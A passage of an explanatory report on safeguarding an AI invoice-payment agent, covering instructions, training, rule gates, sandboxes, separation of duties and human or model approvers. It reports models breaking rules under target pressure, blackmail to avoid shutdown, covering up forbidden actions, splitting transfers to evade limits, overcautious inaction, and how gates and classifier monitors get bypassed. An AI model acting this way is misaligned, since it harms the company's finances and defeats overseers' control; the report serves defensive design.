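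Wages showed the opposite pattern. When given only a goal of cutting costs, the models set wages below the legal minimum in 0% to 25% of cases, depending on the model. When the user asked for an illegal wage, they did so in 44% to 100% of cases. The wage prompts stated the legal minimum.

In a longer version of the test, agents worked through 30 periods and remembered earlier ones. Their performance target rose every ten periods, while a control group kept the original target. In the investment scenario, no agent broke the cap in the first ten periods. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. The control group never broke the cap, which suggests that the higher target caused the violations.

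The jump would have been hard to predict from the separate investment cases, where GPT-5.4 broke a rule in only 0.3% of its actions. Under the higher targets, it broke the cap every time. When Ling and colleagues ran the same kind of test on wages, three models, including GPT-5.4, never went below the legal minimum. The other five went below it in 47% to 100% of their decisions in the last ten periods.

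The manufacturer can avoid some of these conflicts by wording the task carefully. An instruction to clear the queue by Friday conflicts with the delivery-record rule whenever the warehouse is late with its paperwork. If the instruction is to pay each invoice or refer it to the accounts team by Friday, the agent can meet its target without breaking the rule.

### How far training carries over

Training might make an agent less likely to break a rule under this kind of pressure, but only if what it learned carries over to the new situation. Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted mostly of chat without tool use. When Anthropic tested the models in fictional dilemmas where they could act through tools, they sometimes behaved very badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

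In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the test. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the AI's choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

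Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma but had no decision of its own to make. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model trained on them did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

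Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A good score on a published safety test is therefore weak evidence if the developer trained the model on similar cases, and the manufacturer should ask whether it did.

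*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is more encouraging. The researchers had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits over several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks to train against, and there are none for the manufacturer's own specific risks, such as paying an instalment without approval.

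Two models can also have different values after the same final training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that the result depends on which documents about desired behaviour the model was trained on beforehand. A description of the final training stage is therefore not enough to judge a model, and a new version needs fresh tests even if the developer reports using the same method.

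Anthropic has applied the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports substantial improvement, but problems remain. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, partly to anticipate how future training will affect their behaviour. This suggests that developers cannot yet reliably predict these effects from the training material.

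Good training is a reason for the manufacturer to choose one model over another, because it makes fraud or sabotage by the agent less likely. But it does not teach the agent the manufacturer's own rules or guarantee that it will follow them.

### What instructions do well

Instructions are still worth having, mainly because they can cover cases that nobody foresaw. For example, a supplier might bill the manufacturer for a stand at a trade fair, which will never have a delivery record, or send an invoice in an unfamiliar currency. Writing a software rule for every such case would be impractical, but a one-sentence instruction to leave unusual invoices unpaid and ask the accounts team covers many of them, as long as the agent recognises them as unusual.

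One of Ling and colleagues' wage cases shows this flexibility. A company's draft plan proposed paying new staff 2,180 yuan a month during probation, although the prompt gave the legal minimum as 2,320. The agent had to recommend pay and comment on whether the plan was efficient and competitive. Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the highest overall violation rate, raised the figure to 2,320, citing the legal minimum.

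Instructions are also cheap. A 500-word set is roughly 700 tokens. If the agent reads it at ten steps for each of 10,000 invoices a month, that adds 70 million tokens, or $350 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Even a brief human check of every payment would cost far more.

A sensible instruction should rarely block legitimate actions (false denials), because the agent can take context into account. For example, if a supplier combines two deliveries on one invoice, a simple program that looks for a single matching record will reject the invoice, but an agent can find both records and add them up.

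Very cautious models are an exception. In Ling and colleagues' cases about hidden fees, GLM-5 took no action 77% of the time, even when nobody was pressing it to break a rule. An invoice agent that did nothing that often would leave most suppliers unpaid, but its violation rate could still be low because the rate excludes cases where the agent takes no action.

### What still gets through

Suppose 500 of the manufacturer's 10,000 monthly invoices arrive without a required approval or delivery record. If the agent holds back 95% of them, it still pays 25, the number of rule breaches in the company's risk and control matrix. Clearer wording, a new conversation for each invoice and a target that allows for late paperwork might raise the share held back to 98%, which would leave 10 bad payments. The improvement would be worthwhile and cost almost nothing.

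Most of the 60 ordinary mistakes would remain, since they happen even when the agent follows every rule. Telling the agent to check its work may catch some errors, but it often makes the same mistake on the second reading.

The 15 frauds could all get through as well, because an agent that obeys its instructions would still pay the fraudster when the account on record is the fraudster's. The company can warn the agent to ignore orders hidden in invoices, but the model receives both the warning and the hidden order as text, and nothing outside the model ensures that it follows the warning.

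On these assumptions, 85 of the 100 bad payments remain, worth about $85,000 a month. The manufacturer should still plan its other controls for all 100, because a new model, a longer prompt or a tighter deadline could undo the improvement without anyone noticing. It should also remove the agent's permission to edit supplier records, since an instruction forbidding edits is not a substitute.

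## Enforcing limits outside the model

The invoice agent produces a request, such as "pay invoice 4471, $1,800", and other software carries it out. Between the agent and that software, a company can add hard constraints that apply to the request regardless of the agent's reasoning.

### How a payment passes through the limits

The manufacturer can place five limits between the agent and the bank: narrow permissions, amount limits, a rule-based gate, an approval tied to the exact payment, and a sandbox.

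Permissions determine which requests can succeed. The agent gets its own account, with permission to read invoices, request payments, mark invoices as paid and email suppliers, but not to edit supplier records. The payment tool can also be restricted to accept only a supplier number and look up the bank account itself, so that the agent cannot enter a different account number. Companies have long restricted staff accounts in this way, and the Center for Internet Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) applies the Center's general security controls to agents.

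A $10,000 cap on payments without approval stops the agent from paying $18,000 on an invoice for $1,800, but not from paying $1,800 on an invoice for $180. The manufacturer therefore also limits the total paid against each order to the order's value. A daily ceiling of $600,000, somewhat above the usual $500,000, limits the damage if every other check fails.

The gate is a program that compares each request with a list of rules. It looks up the order, checks for a delivery record, and rejects an invoice if its number matches one the company has already paid. It has to get these facts from the company's own systems, because if it relied on the agent's account of the order, it would repeat the agent's mistakes.

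The gate also needs to handle its own errors safely. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which describes a way to turn an agent's written instructions into enforceable rules, recommends blocking every action when the rule engine hits an error. Engineers call this failing closed. A gate that failed open, allowing actions during errors, would let the agent pay unchecked invoices whenever the order database was down.

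The manufacturer's accounts team can write the rules once, because the agent always does the same job. For agents with varied work, *Sapien* (2026) proposes that a language model write a separate policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. The model writes the policy before the agent starts work, so instructions hidden in an invoice cannot influence it. Other software then checks every action against the policy. However, if the model misunderstands the task, the software will enforce the wrong rules.

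An approval should cover only the payment it was given for. Otherwise the agent could use it for a different one. Software can prevent this with a digest, a short code calculated from the full content of the request, so that changing the amount or the supplier changes the code. The payment system recalculates the code just before paying, refuses the payment if the code doesn't match the one approved, and cancels the approval after one use.

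A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files a program can change and which network addresses it can reach. It is most useful for agents that run commands, because a command to delete a file can be written in many ways, and a gate that checks the text may not recognise them all. The sandbox acts when the program tries to delete the file, however the command was worded. The invoice agent's sandbox could allow connections only to the accounting and email systems, so the agent could not reach the bank by any other route.

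### What to do when an action breaks a rule

A control does not have to respond to every violation in the same way. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for writing rules about the order and content of an agent's actions, with four levels of response:

| Response | The action | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Goes ahead | Continues, while the software records a warning |
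| Warn | Does not run, unless the agent immediately repeats exactly the same request | Receives a warning and can try something else |
| Block | Does not run | Receives an error and can try something else, but the run ends after repeated violations |
| Halt | Does not run | Stops at once |

The "warn" level is a soft constraint, because the agent can still go ahead after the warning. It suits a rule with many legitimate exceptions, such as a preferred order for processing invoices. The manufacturer should block a payment that has no delivery record, and halt the agent when it reaches the daily ceiling, because by then many payments have probably gone wrong.

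Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures such as repeating a step for every item in a list. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by the weighted share of rules it followed. Warnings raised the average score for five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87. Blocking, with a forced stop after three violations of the same rule, gave three models lower scores than no enforcement did. Kimi-K2.6's score, for example, fell from 0.83 to 0.72.

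Forced stops lowered agents' scores by preventing them from recovering and finishing the procedure. That is a drawback, but the tools in this test only did arithmetic. If an agent's next step would be to pay $50,000 to the wrong supplier, leaving the procedure unfinished may be better. The test did not include an immediate halt.

They also warn that stopping partway through a procedure can cause harm. If the manufacturer halts its agent after it pays an invoice but before it marks the invoice as paid, someone may pay it again. The payment system can avoid this by doing both steps together.

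Software can enforce a rule beforehand only if some action would break it beyond repair. For example, it can enforce "Never pay before delivery" because nothing the agent does later can undo the breach. Failing to answer a complaint doesn't immediately break the rule "Answer every supplier's complaint", so software can't enforce that rule beforehand; the agent might still answer later. Adding a deadline makes a violation detectable, but only once the deadline has passed.

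The wording of a refusal also affects what the agent does next. *Sapien* returns refusals to the agent so that it can correct itself without involving the user. This works well when the message is "delivery record missing" and the agent has not looked for the record. If the message is only "amount exceeds $10,000", the agent might split the payment, so the message should also include an instruction to refer the invoice to the accounts team.

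### An experiment with several layers

Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, measured how much several of these layers contribute. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a system that checks an agent's commands before they run on a computer. Jing tested eight versions of it, from no control to the full system, on 313 cases:

- 54 legitimate tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
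- 122 bypass attempts, which disguised a forbidden operation
- 31 attempts to change an action after approval or to misuse an approval
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file

Five of the bypass attempts could never have run, so Jing calculated attack success from the other 117. These are the main results:

| Version | Successful attacks | Attack success | Legitimate tasks blocked |
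|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 115 of 117 | 98.3% | 0% |
| Text-matching gate | 51 of 117 | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate | 36 of 117 | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate and sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The text-matching gate stopped 64 attacks. The full gate, which could also take requests in a fixed format and handled faults better, stopped 15 more. The sandbox then stopped 27 of the remaining 36. If Jing had reported only the final figure, readers might have credited the gate with protection that came from the operating system.

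Another version accepted only fixed-format requests, which name an operation and its target in separate fields, so the gate did not have to interpret a command. Four of 18 attacks succeeded against it. Eighteen attacks are too few for a firm comparison, but the format suits the invoice agent well because a payment request needs only a few fields.

The tests also supported tying approvals to exact actions. When the system rechecked a file's contents just before running it, it blocked 90% of attacks involving changed actions or misused approvals, up from 61%. An early version checked only the description of the approved action. In two of seven tests, someone could swap the file after approval and the system would delete a decoy. Another version accepted some approvals more than once.

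These were two of four defects that Jing found by running the system, after design reviews had missed them. The third stopped part of the system from working and made the gate refuse every request of certain kinds, which looked like extra strictness in the overall results. The fourth caused the audit log to lose records.

Jing also had three language models judge 150 of the cases, five times each, with instructions to require explicit approval for anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the bypass cases, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The models gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases. Their decisions cost $0.22 each on average, which would come to $2,200 a month for the manufacturer's 10,000 invoices. A rule-based gate avoids this cost because it doesn't use a model.

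### How far to trust these results

The models might perform better in practice than their results suggest, because Jing counted every request for approval as granted. This is reasonable for an agent that can approve its own actions. But GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of its decisions, and a careful person would have refused some of those requests. Under the same assumption, even the version of the gate with a sandbox allowed 23% of the openly dangerous operations, a weakness that the 7.7% figure does not show.

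The comparison between the models and the full system is also uneven. The models judged 59 bypass cases five times each, and the majority answer counted, whereas the system judged 117 cases once each. Jing therefore treats the comparison as evidence of which performed better, not of exactly how much better, and the gaps are large enough that the direction is hard to doubt.

The sandbox figure needs more caution because Jing partly modelled the sandbox's behaviour instead of running every case. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks on the real system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. This is close to the original 7.7%, but partly by luck. The model had predicted only 3.0% for those 66, and the attacks it predicted would succeed were not the ones that did. One attack deleted a file outside the permitted area because the real sandbox restricted deletions less tightly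 than other changes.

A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing tried 88 attacks on the real system with and without it. The sandbox stopped 45 attacks that ran without it, and no attack ran only with the sandbox on.

These results come from one author, who built both the system and its tests and ran them on one Windows computer. The attacks were computer commands, which offer many more ways to disguise an action than a payment form does. The manufacturer should therefore not expect its own gate to let through 30.8% of bad payments, or to match any other figure in the table. The finding that carries over is that a second kind of limit can catch much of what the first one misses.

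### Good rules and weak rules

Gates in the same place can differ greatly in what they stop. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four gates against 33 attack variants aimed at an agent that could send email, change files and adjust industrial equipment. A gate that checked only whether the agent was allowed to use a tool would let through 27 variants. Simple checks on the details of each request reduced this to 18, and more careful checks to six. A gate that allowed only what the current task required let through one.

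With the strictest gate in place, two small language models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack runs, but the gate let only 1.3% and 7.7% succeed. Most of the protection therefore came from the gate rather than the models. However, the attacks in these runs did not adapt to the gate, and the models were much weaker than current ones.

An otherwise good gate becomes much less effective when rules are missing. In a simulation where the agent always obeyed the attacker, average harm on a ten-point scale was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being absent, and 3.21 when that chance was 40%. The exact values depend on how the researchers scored harm, but the increase is a reason for the manufacturer to check its gate against every row of its risk and control matrix.

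*PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from checking the actions of agents that adjust 18 phone settings to save battery power. The agents must follow rules such as keeping accurate location tracking on during navigation. Without a check, 17.0% of proposed actions broke a rule, compared with 0.59% with one. The remaining violations involved combinations of settings that the rules did not cover.

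This result is weaker evidence for hard constraints than it seems, because a language model does the checking. The model receives the rules and the proposed settings, then approves, corrects or rejects each setting. The result shows that a separate check against explicit rules can work well, but the checker could still misread a rule in a way that ordinary software would not.

When the researchers told the agent to act harmfully, 24.5% of unchecked actions broke a rule. Unconditional rules cut this to 7.9%, and adding rules that depended on what the user was doing cut it to 1.6%. The invoice agent needs both kinds of rule. "Never pay the same invoice twice" always applies, but whether an invoice needs a delivery record depends on whether the company bought goods or services.

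PowerLens sometimes changes a forbidden setting to the nearest permitted value. That makes sense for screen brightness but would be a mistake for payments. If an agent tries to pay a supplier $18,000 instead of $1,800, reducing the payment to a $10,000 limit would still overpay the supplier by $8,200.

### Why blocked attempts still matter

An attempt at a forbidden payment is worth examining even when the gate stops it and the company loses nothing. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) illustrate why in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They put two models in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums to avoid it. In one version of the bank, software blocked forbidden transfers; in another, it recorded them but let them go through. A third version gave the models no tools, so they could only answer in text.

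Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it attempted or completed a forbidden transfer in 63% of ordinary requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. Mistral 7B broke no rules on ordinary requests but broke them on 76% of ambiguous ones. A model's answers about a policy therefore don't reliably predict what it will do with a payment tool.

When a task required some arithmetic first, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the version that blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases in the version that allowed them. The gap does not measure how much harm the block prevented, because the 41% comes from the version where the software blocked nothing, although Yu and colleagues attribute the gap largely to blocking. It is safer to conclude that an agent can attempt violations very often while the record of completed transfers shows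 none.

Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study covers one simulated task. Current models may well attempt fewer violations, but the reason for counting attempts does not depend on the exact rate.

Suppose the manufacturer's gate misses one in 50 forbidden payments. If the agent attempts 25 a month, one gets through every two months on average. If a model update raises that to 500 a month, ten get through every month on average, even though the gate still blocks 98%. The company could spot the problem from the rise in refusals long before it noticed the missing money.

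Refusals should be counted separately for each rule. A sudden rise in payments without delivery records might mean that the agent has started ignoring the rule or that the warehouse is behind on its paperwork. Someone has to look at a few cases to find out which.

### What gets past a limit that works

A hard constraint can work as designed and still allow a harmful action. In the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the attacks that beat the strictest gate all came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report and the attacker got it to write a false one. More checks on file names or recipients would not have helped, because only the content was wrong. In the manufacturer's 15 frauds, each payment also satisfies every rule, but the account number on record is false.

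An agent can also exceed a limit by splitting a transaction into smaller ones that are each allowed. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a user asked Llama or Mistral to transfer $2,000, and the agent proposed two transfers of $1,000. The policy banned this, and nobody had told the agent to evade the limit. Yu and colleagues report several such cases but do not give a rate.

A limit on each payment cannot prevent splitting, so the gate has to add up related payments. The manufacturer's limit per order covers an agent that pays one invoice in instalments, but not a $30,000 purchase that an employee has divided into four orders. A monthly total for each supplier would catch more splitting, but it would also hold up legitimate payments to suppliers in busy months.

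Other limits fail because someone set them too broadly. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage in a service that customers use to track their costs. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It blames "misconfigured access controls" and says the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action.

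According to Amazon, the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two accounts differ on who or what was at fault, but in both, the access controls did not stop the change. If Amazon is right that a person could have done the same thing, that is a reason to narrow everyone's permissions.

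Even a well-configured boundary may not hold against the most capable agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a hardened test network in every completed run.

### The cost of false denials

Stricter limits usually block more legitimate work. In Jing's experiment, the gate alone blocked none of the 54 legitimate tasks, but adding the sandbox blocked six, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. Jing's original figure was 20.4%, but five of the 11 refusals were errors in the model of the sandbox, which had treated reading a file as changing it.

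The six real refusals occurred because the gate allowed the agent to work in two areas of the computer, while the sandbox allowed changes in only one. Some tasks passed the gate and then failed at the sandbox. Making the two limits match would probably remove some of these refusals without making the system less safe. Before loosening a rule, a company should check whether its controls are inconsistent.

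Strict limits do not always reduce task completion. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, an agent using the larger of two models completed 99% of legitimate tasks both with and without the strictest gate. With the smaller model, the gate raised completion from 50% to 71% by stopping the model from taking unauthorised steps of its own.

Counting only refusals can also understate how much a control interferes with legitimate work. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which evaluates whether tools are safe for agents to use, found that a cautious policy admitted several harmless tools only with restrictions, which made them less useful but did not count as rejections. Similarly, an invoice held for three days over a missing document and then paid would not count as a refused payment, although the supplier would notice the delay.

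*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* reports from field testing that overly narrow rules make agents much less useful and lead developers to switch the protections off. Slightly looser rules that developers leave on may therefore prevent more harm than strict ones they disable because of too many false denials.

### Applying the limits to the invoice agent

Suppose the manufacturer puts all these limits in place. It plans for all 100 bad payments a month, without relying on the agent's instructions to prevent any of them. The results might look like this:

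| Failure | Bad payments without controls | Blocked | Still paid | Why some get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 60 | 48 | 12 | A supplier sends the same bill under a new number, and the order has room for both |
| Missing approval or delivery record | 25 | 22 | 3 | A delivery record exists but covers only part of the goods |
| Payment to a fraudster's account | 15 | 0 | 15 | The supplier's record already contains the false account |
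| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 | |

The manufacturer could block the three payments for incomplete deliveries by comparing every invoiced quantity with the delivery record. But many of its suppliers send goods in several shipments, and the warehouse often records them late, so this rule would hold up far more good invoices than bad ones. It therefore decides to let the three payments through and look for them afterwards.

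The remaining rules still cause some false denials. The gate may reject an invoice that combines two deliveries, or a bill for a trade fair stand. If it wrongly holds 200 invoices a month and each takes ten minutes to sort out, the work takes about 33 hours and, at $40 an hour, costs about $1,300.

The 70 blocked payments total about $70,000. If suppliers would have returned 90% of that money anyway, the gate saves $7,000 a month, still well above the cost of the false denials. If the gate wrongly held 11.1% of legitimate invoices, as in Jing's experiment, staff would have to handle about 1,100 held invoices a month. That would take about 183 hours and cost $7,300, slightly more than the $7,000 saved.

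This calculation covers an ordinary month. It leaves out the rare day when an agent makes the same error on every invoice, when the limits on orders and daily totals could prevent a very large loss. It also leaves out any loss of goodwill among suppliers who wait for payment. The manufacturer can improve the balance by letting the gate recognise combined deliveries and by adding a separate rule for service invoices that requires a manager to confirm that the company received the service.

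The 15 frauds make up half of the remaining bad payments and most of the likely loss. A tighter gate would not stop them, so the company needs someone to question each change of bank details before the new account goes into the supplier's record.

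## Separating duties and requiring approval

A clerk who can both change a supplier's bank details and pay the supplier can steal from the company without help. The clerk enters their own account number, pays a genuine invoice and then restores the old number. If a colleague has to approve the change, the clerk must either deceive that colleague or persuade them to join in.

Accountants therefore try to assign four duties to different people: authorising transactions, holding the assets, recording what happened, and checking the records against the assets. Each combination of duties in one person makes a particular fraud possible. For example, a cashier who also keeps the books can pocket a customer's $500 payment and record the debt as uncollectable.

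Separating duties deters theft because a thief who needs an accomplice risks being reported. It also catches honest mistakes because a second person checks the transaction independently. Deterrence doesn't reliably work on AI agents, so for them the benefit has to come from the second check and from access rights that prevent any one agent from completing a payment alone.

### Four roles for the invoice agent

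The manufacturer can divide each payment as follows:

| Role | Who fills it | What they must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The invoice agent | Approve or send a payment, or mark one as paid |
| Approve | The rule-based gate, and a person for cases that rules cannot settle | Create or alter a request |
| Execute | A payment service that holds the bank credentials | Pay anything without a valid approval |
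| Reconcile | An accountant who works from the bank's own statement | Propose, approve or send a payment |

Separating duties removes the agent's permission to mark invoices as paid. Because the agent also requests payments, that permission let it both initiate a transaction and record it. The payment service should mark invoices as paid instead.

Changes to supplier records need the same division. One employee enters the new bank details, a second confirms them with the supplier and approves the change, and a third reviews the list of changes.

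### A model that can recommend but not authorise

*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* turns this division into a design for payment agents. Its main principle is that a model's conclusion about a payment never gives it the power to make that payment. The process has five steps:

1. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields, called a financial action intent. The form identifies the agent, the employee who answers for it, the company's standing permission for this kind of payment, the amount, the recipient and the payment route.
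2. Separate software compares the form with the permission, the current policy, the spending limits and any human approval that the payment needs. This software contains no model, so the same inputs always give the same answer.
3. If the form passes, the software issues a short-lived, single-use authorisation for that exact payment. Otherwise it refuses and gives a reason code.
4. The system that sends the money checks the authorisation itself and does not rely on the agent's word.
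5. The payment stays open until the records show that the goods or services arrived and the accounts agree.

The agent can attach its reasons, which may help investigators later but don't affect the decision. Routine, low-risk payments can go through without human approval. Large, unusual or ambiguous payments go to an approver who is independent of whoever owns the standing permission.

The researchers tried 36 simulated attacks on three set-ups. All 36 succeeded when the agent had direct access to payments. Twenty succeeded when the software running the agent also checked payments against the policy. That version blocked payments that were too large or lacked approval, but not repeated payments or payments whose recipient was changed after the check. None succeeded against the full design, and all three set-ups accepted the eight legitimate requests.

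These results are evidence of design effectiveness only. The test used no live model, and the researchers wrote both the attacks and the defences. They did not test stolen keys or collusion, and they note that rates of exactly 0% or 100% are expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or absent.

The design also cannot correct a poor approval. If the approver accepts a fraudster's bank account, the software will issue a valid authorisation to pay it.

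### Choosing between a person, a model and a rule

The three kinds of approver have different strengths:

| Approver | What it can catch | Cost per decision | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Any violation that the company can define exactly | Almost nothing once written | Cases without a rule, and false facts in the company's own records |
| Second model | Odd descriptions, or actions that go beyond the request | $0.22 on average in Jing's experiment | Limits that nobody stated, and errors it shares with the first model |
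| Person | Problems that only outside information reveals, such as a supplier denying a change | $6.67 for ten minutes at $40 an hour | Anything the person approves without looking |

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a way to decide where a check is worth the time it takes. In an experiment on financial briefs, checking every figure took 27 minutes, and an undetected error wasted 600. A full check therefore saved time overall if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600).

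For the manufacturer, reviewing a payment costs $6.67 and catching a bad one prevents a $1,000 loss, so review saves money only if more than 0.67% of payments are bad. The gate from the previous section leaves 30 bad payments among about 9,900, or 0.3%. Having a person review every remaining payment would cost more than it could save, even if the person caught every bad one.

The manufacturer should instead use its employees' time to check requests to change bank details by telephone. Suppose it receives 200 such requests a month, and 15 are fraudulent, each leading to one of the 15 payments to a fraudster. A 15-minute call costs $10, so calling pays for itself if more than 1% of requests are fraudulent, and in this example 7.5% are.

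### How carefully people review

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. To measure review quality, someone has to plant requests that a careful reviewer would refuse.

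Anthropic studied human approval of agent actions with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

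The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an accountant handling company money. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Reviewers also seem to become less thorough over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of this change, but the researchers did not measure its quality directly. Approval of human-written code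 in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Approval can also fail because the person is never asked or isn't told what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to "approve invoice 4471" has the same weakness if it doesn't tell the approver that $1,800 would go to an account added yesterday, which would be a reason to stop.

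Asking people to approve more actions can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource that every request uses. It also found that people often disagree about what is risky. Reviewers' agreement on 125 actions scored 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The manufacturer should give its approvers written criteria, because "refuse anything suspicious" will mean different things to different people.

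The organization can also limit how many requests each approver handles in a day, rotate approvers, and look into long runs of approvals. Planting a few false requests each month would show whether approvers still notice them.

### What a second model adds

The first version of Anthropic's classifier worked in two stages. A quick filter flagged suspicious actions, and a slower stage reasoned about whatever the filter had flagged. Anthropic measured false denials on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

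| Version | False denials | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false denials but let more unwanted actions through. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. It might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

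In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much higher miss rates when they tested the automatic approvers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files. Claude Code's approver allowed 54% of the actions outside the permitted scope, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. Claude Code's approver also blocked 37% of the permitted actions. Stronger models did not reliably do better.

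The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look because they involve different kinds of actions. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, most of the actions were wrong only because of an unstated limit, such as a rule that the user could delete only their own files. Of 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the information the agent had gathered. Payments are closer to the second case because a $1,800 transfer does not look dangerous in itself.

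When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the approvers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and they blocked fewer permitted actions. The agents also improved, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the rules stated. The rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a company's are likely to be. Still, writing down who may approve what, and up to what amount, is probably a better first step than buying a stronger model.

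An approver may recognise a violation and still let it pass. In one run, Codex's approver rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. The manufacturer can avoid this by making missing authorisation grounds for refusal, whatever the estimated risk.

How carefully a model checks work also depends on what it is told about the proposer. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. It caught every error when it was told the true rate. When it was told that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning the model to treat the 3% as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it repeated that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

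Every time the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. This suggests that, at least for errors that a lookup can reveal, software should refuse an approval unless the log shows that the approver opened the relevant records.

### Three approvers with the same mistaken belief

Separate approvers are much less useful when they share a misunderstanding. In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but also sent almost $900 million of its own money, repaying the loan's principal.

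According to the trial court's findings, three people handled the payment. One entered it, a second checked it, and a third gave final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to fill in three fields in the software, but all three people believed that one field was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show how much. They expected the interest to leave, so the warning did not alarm them.

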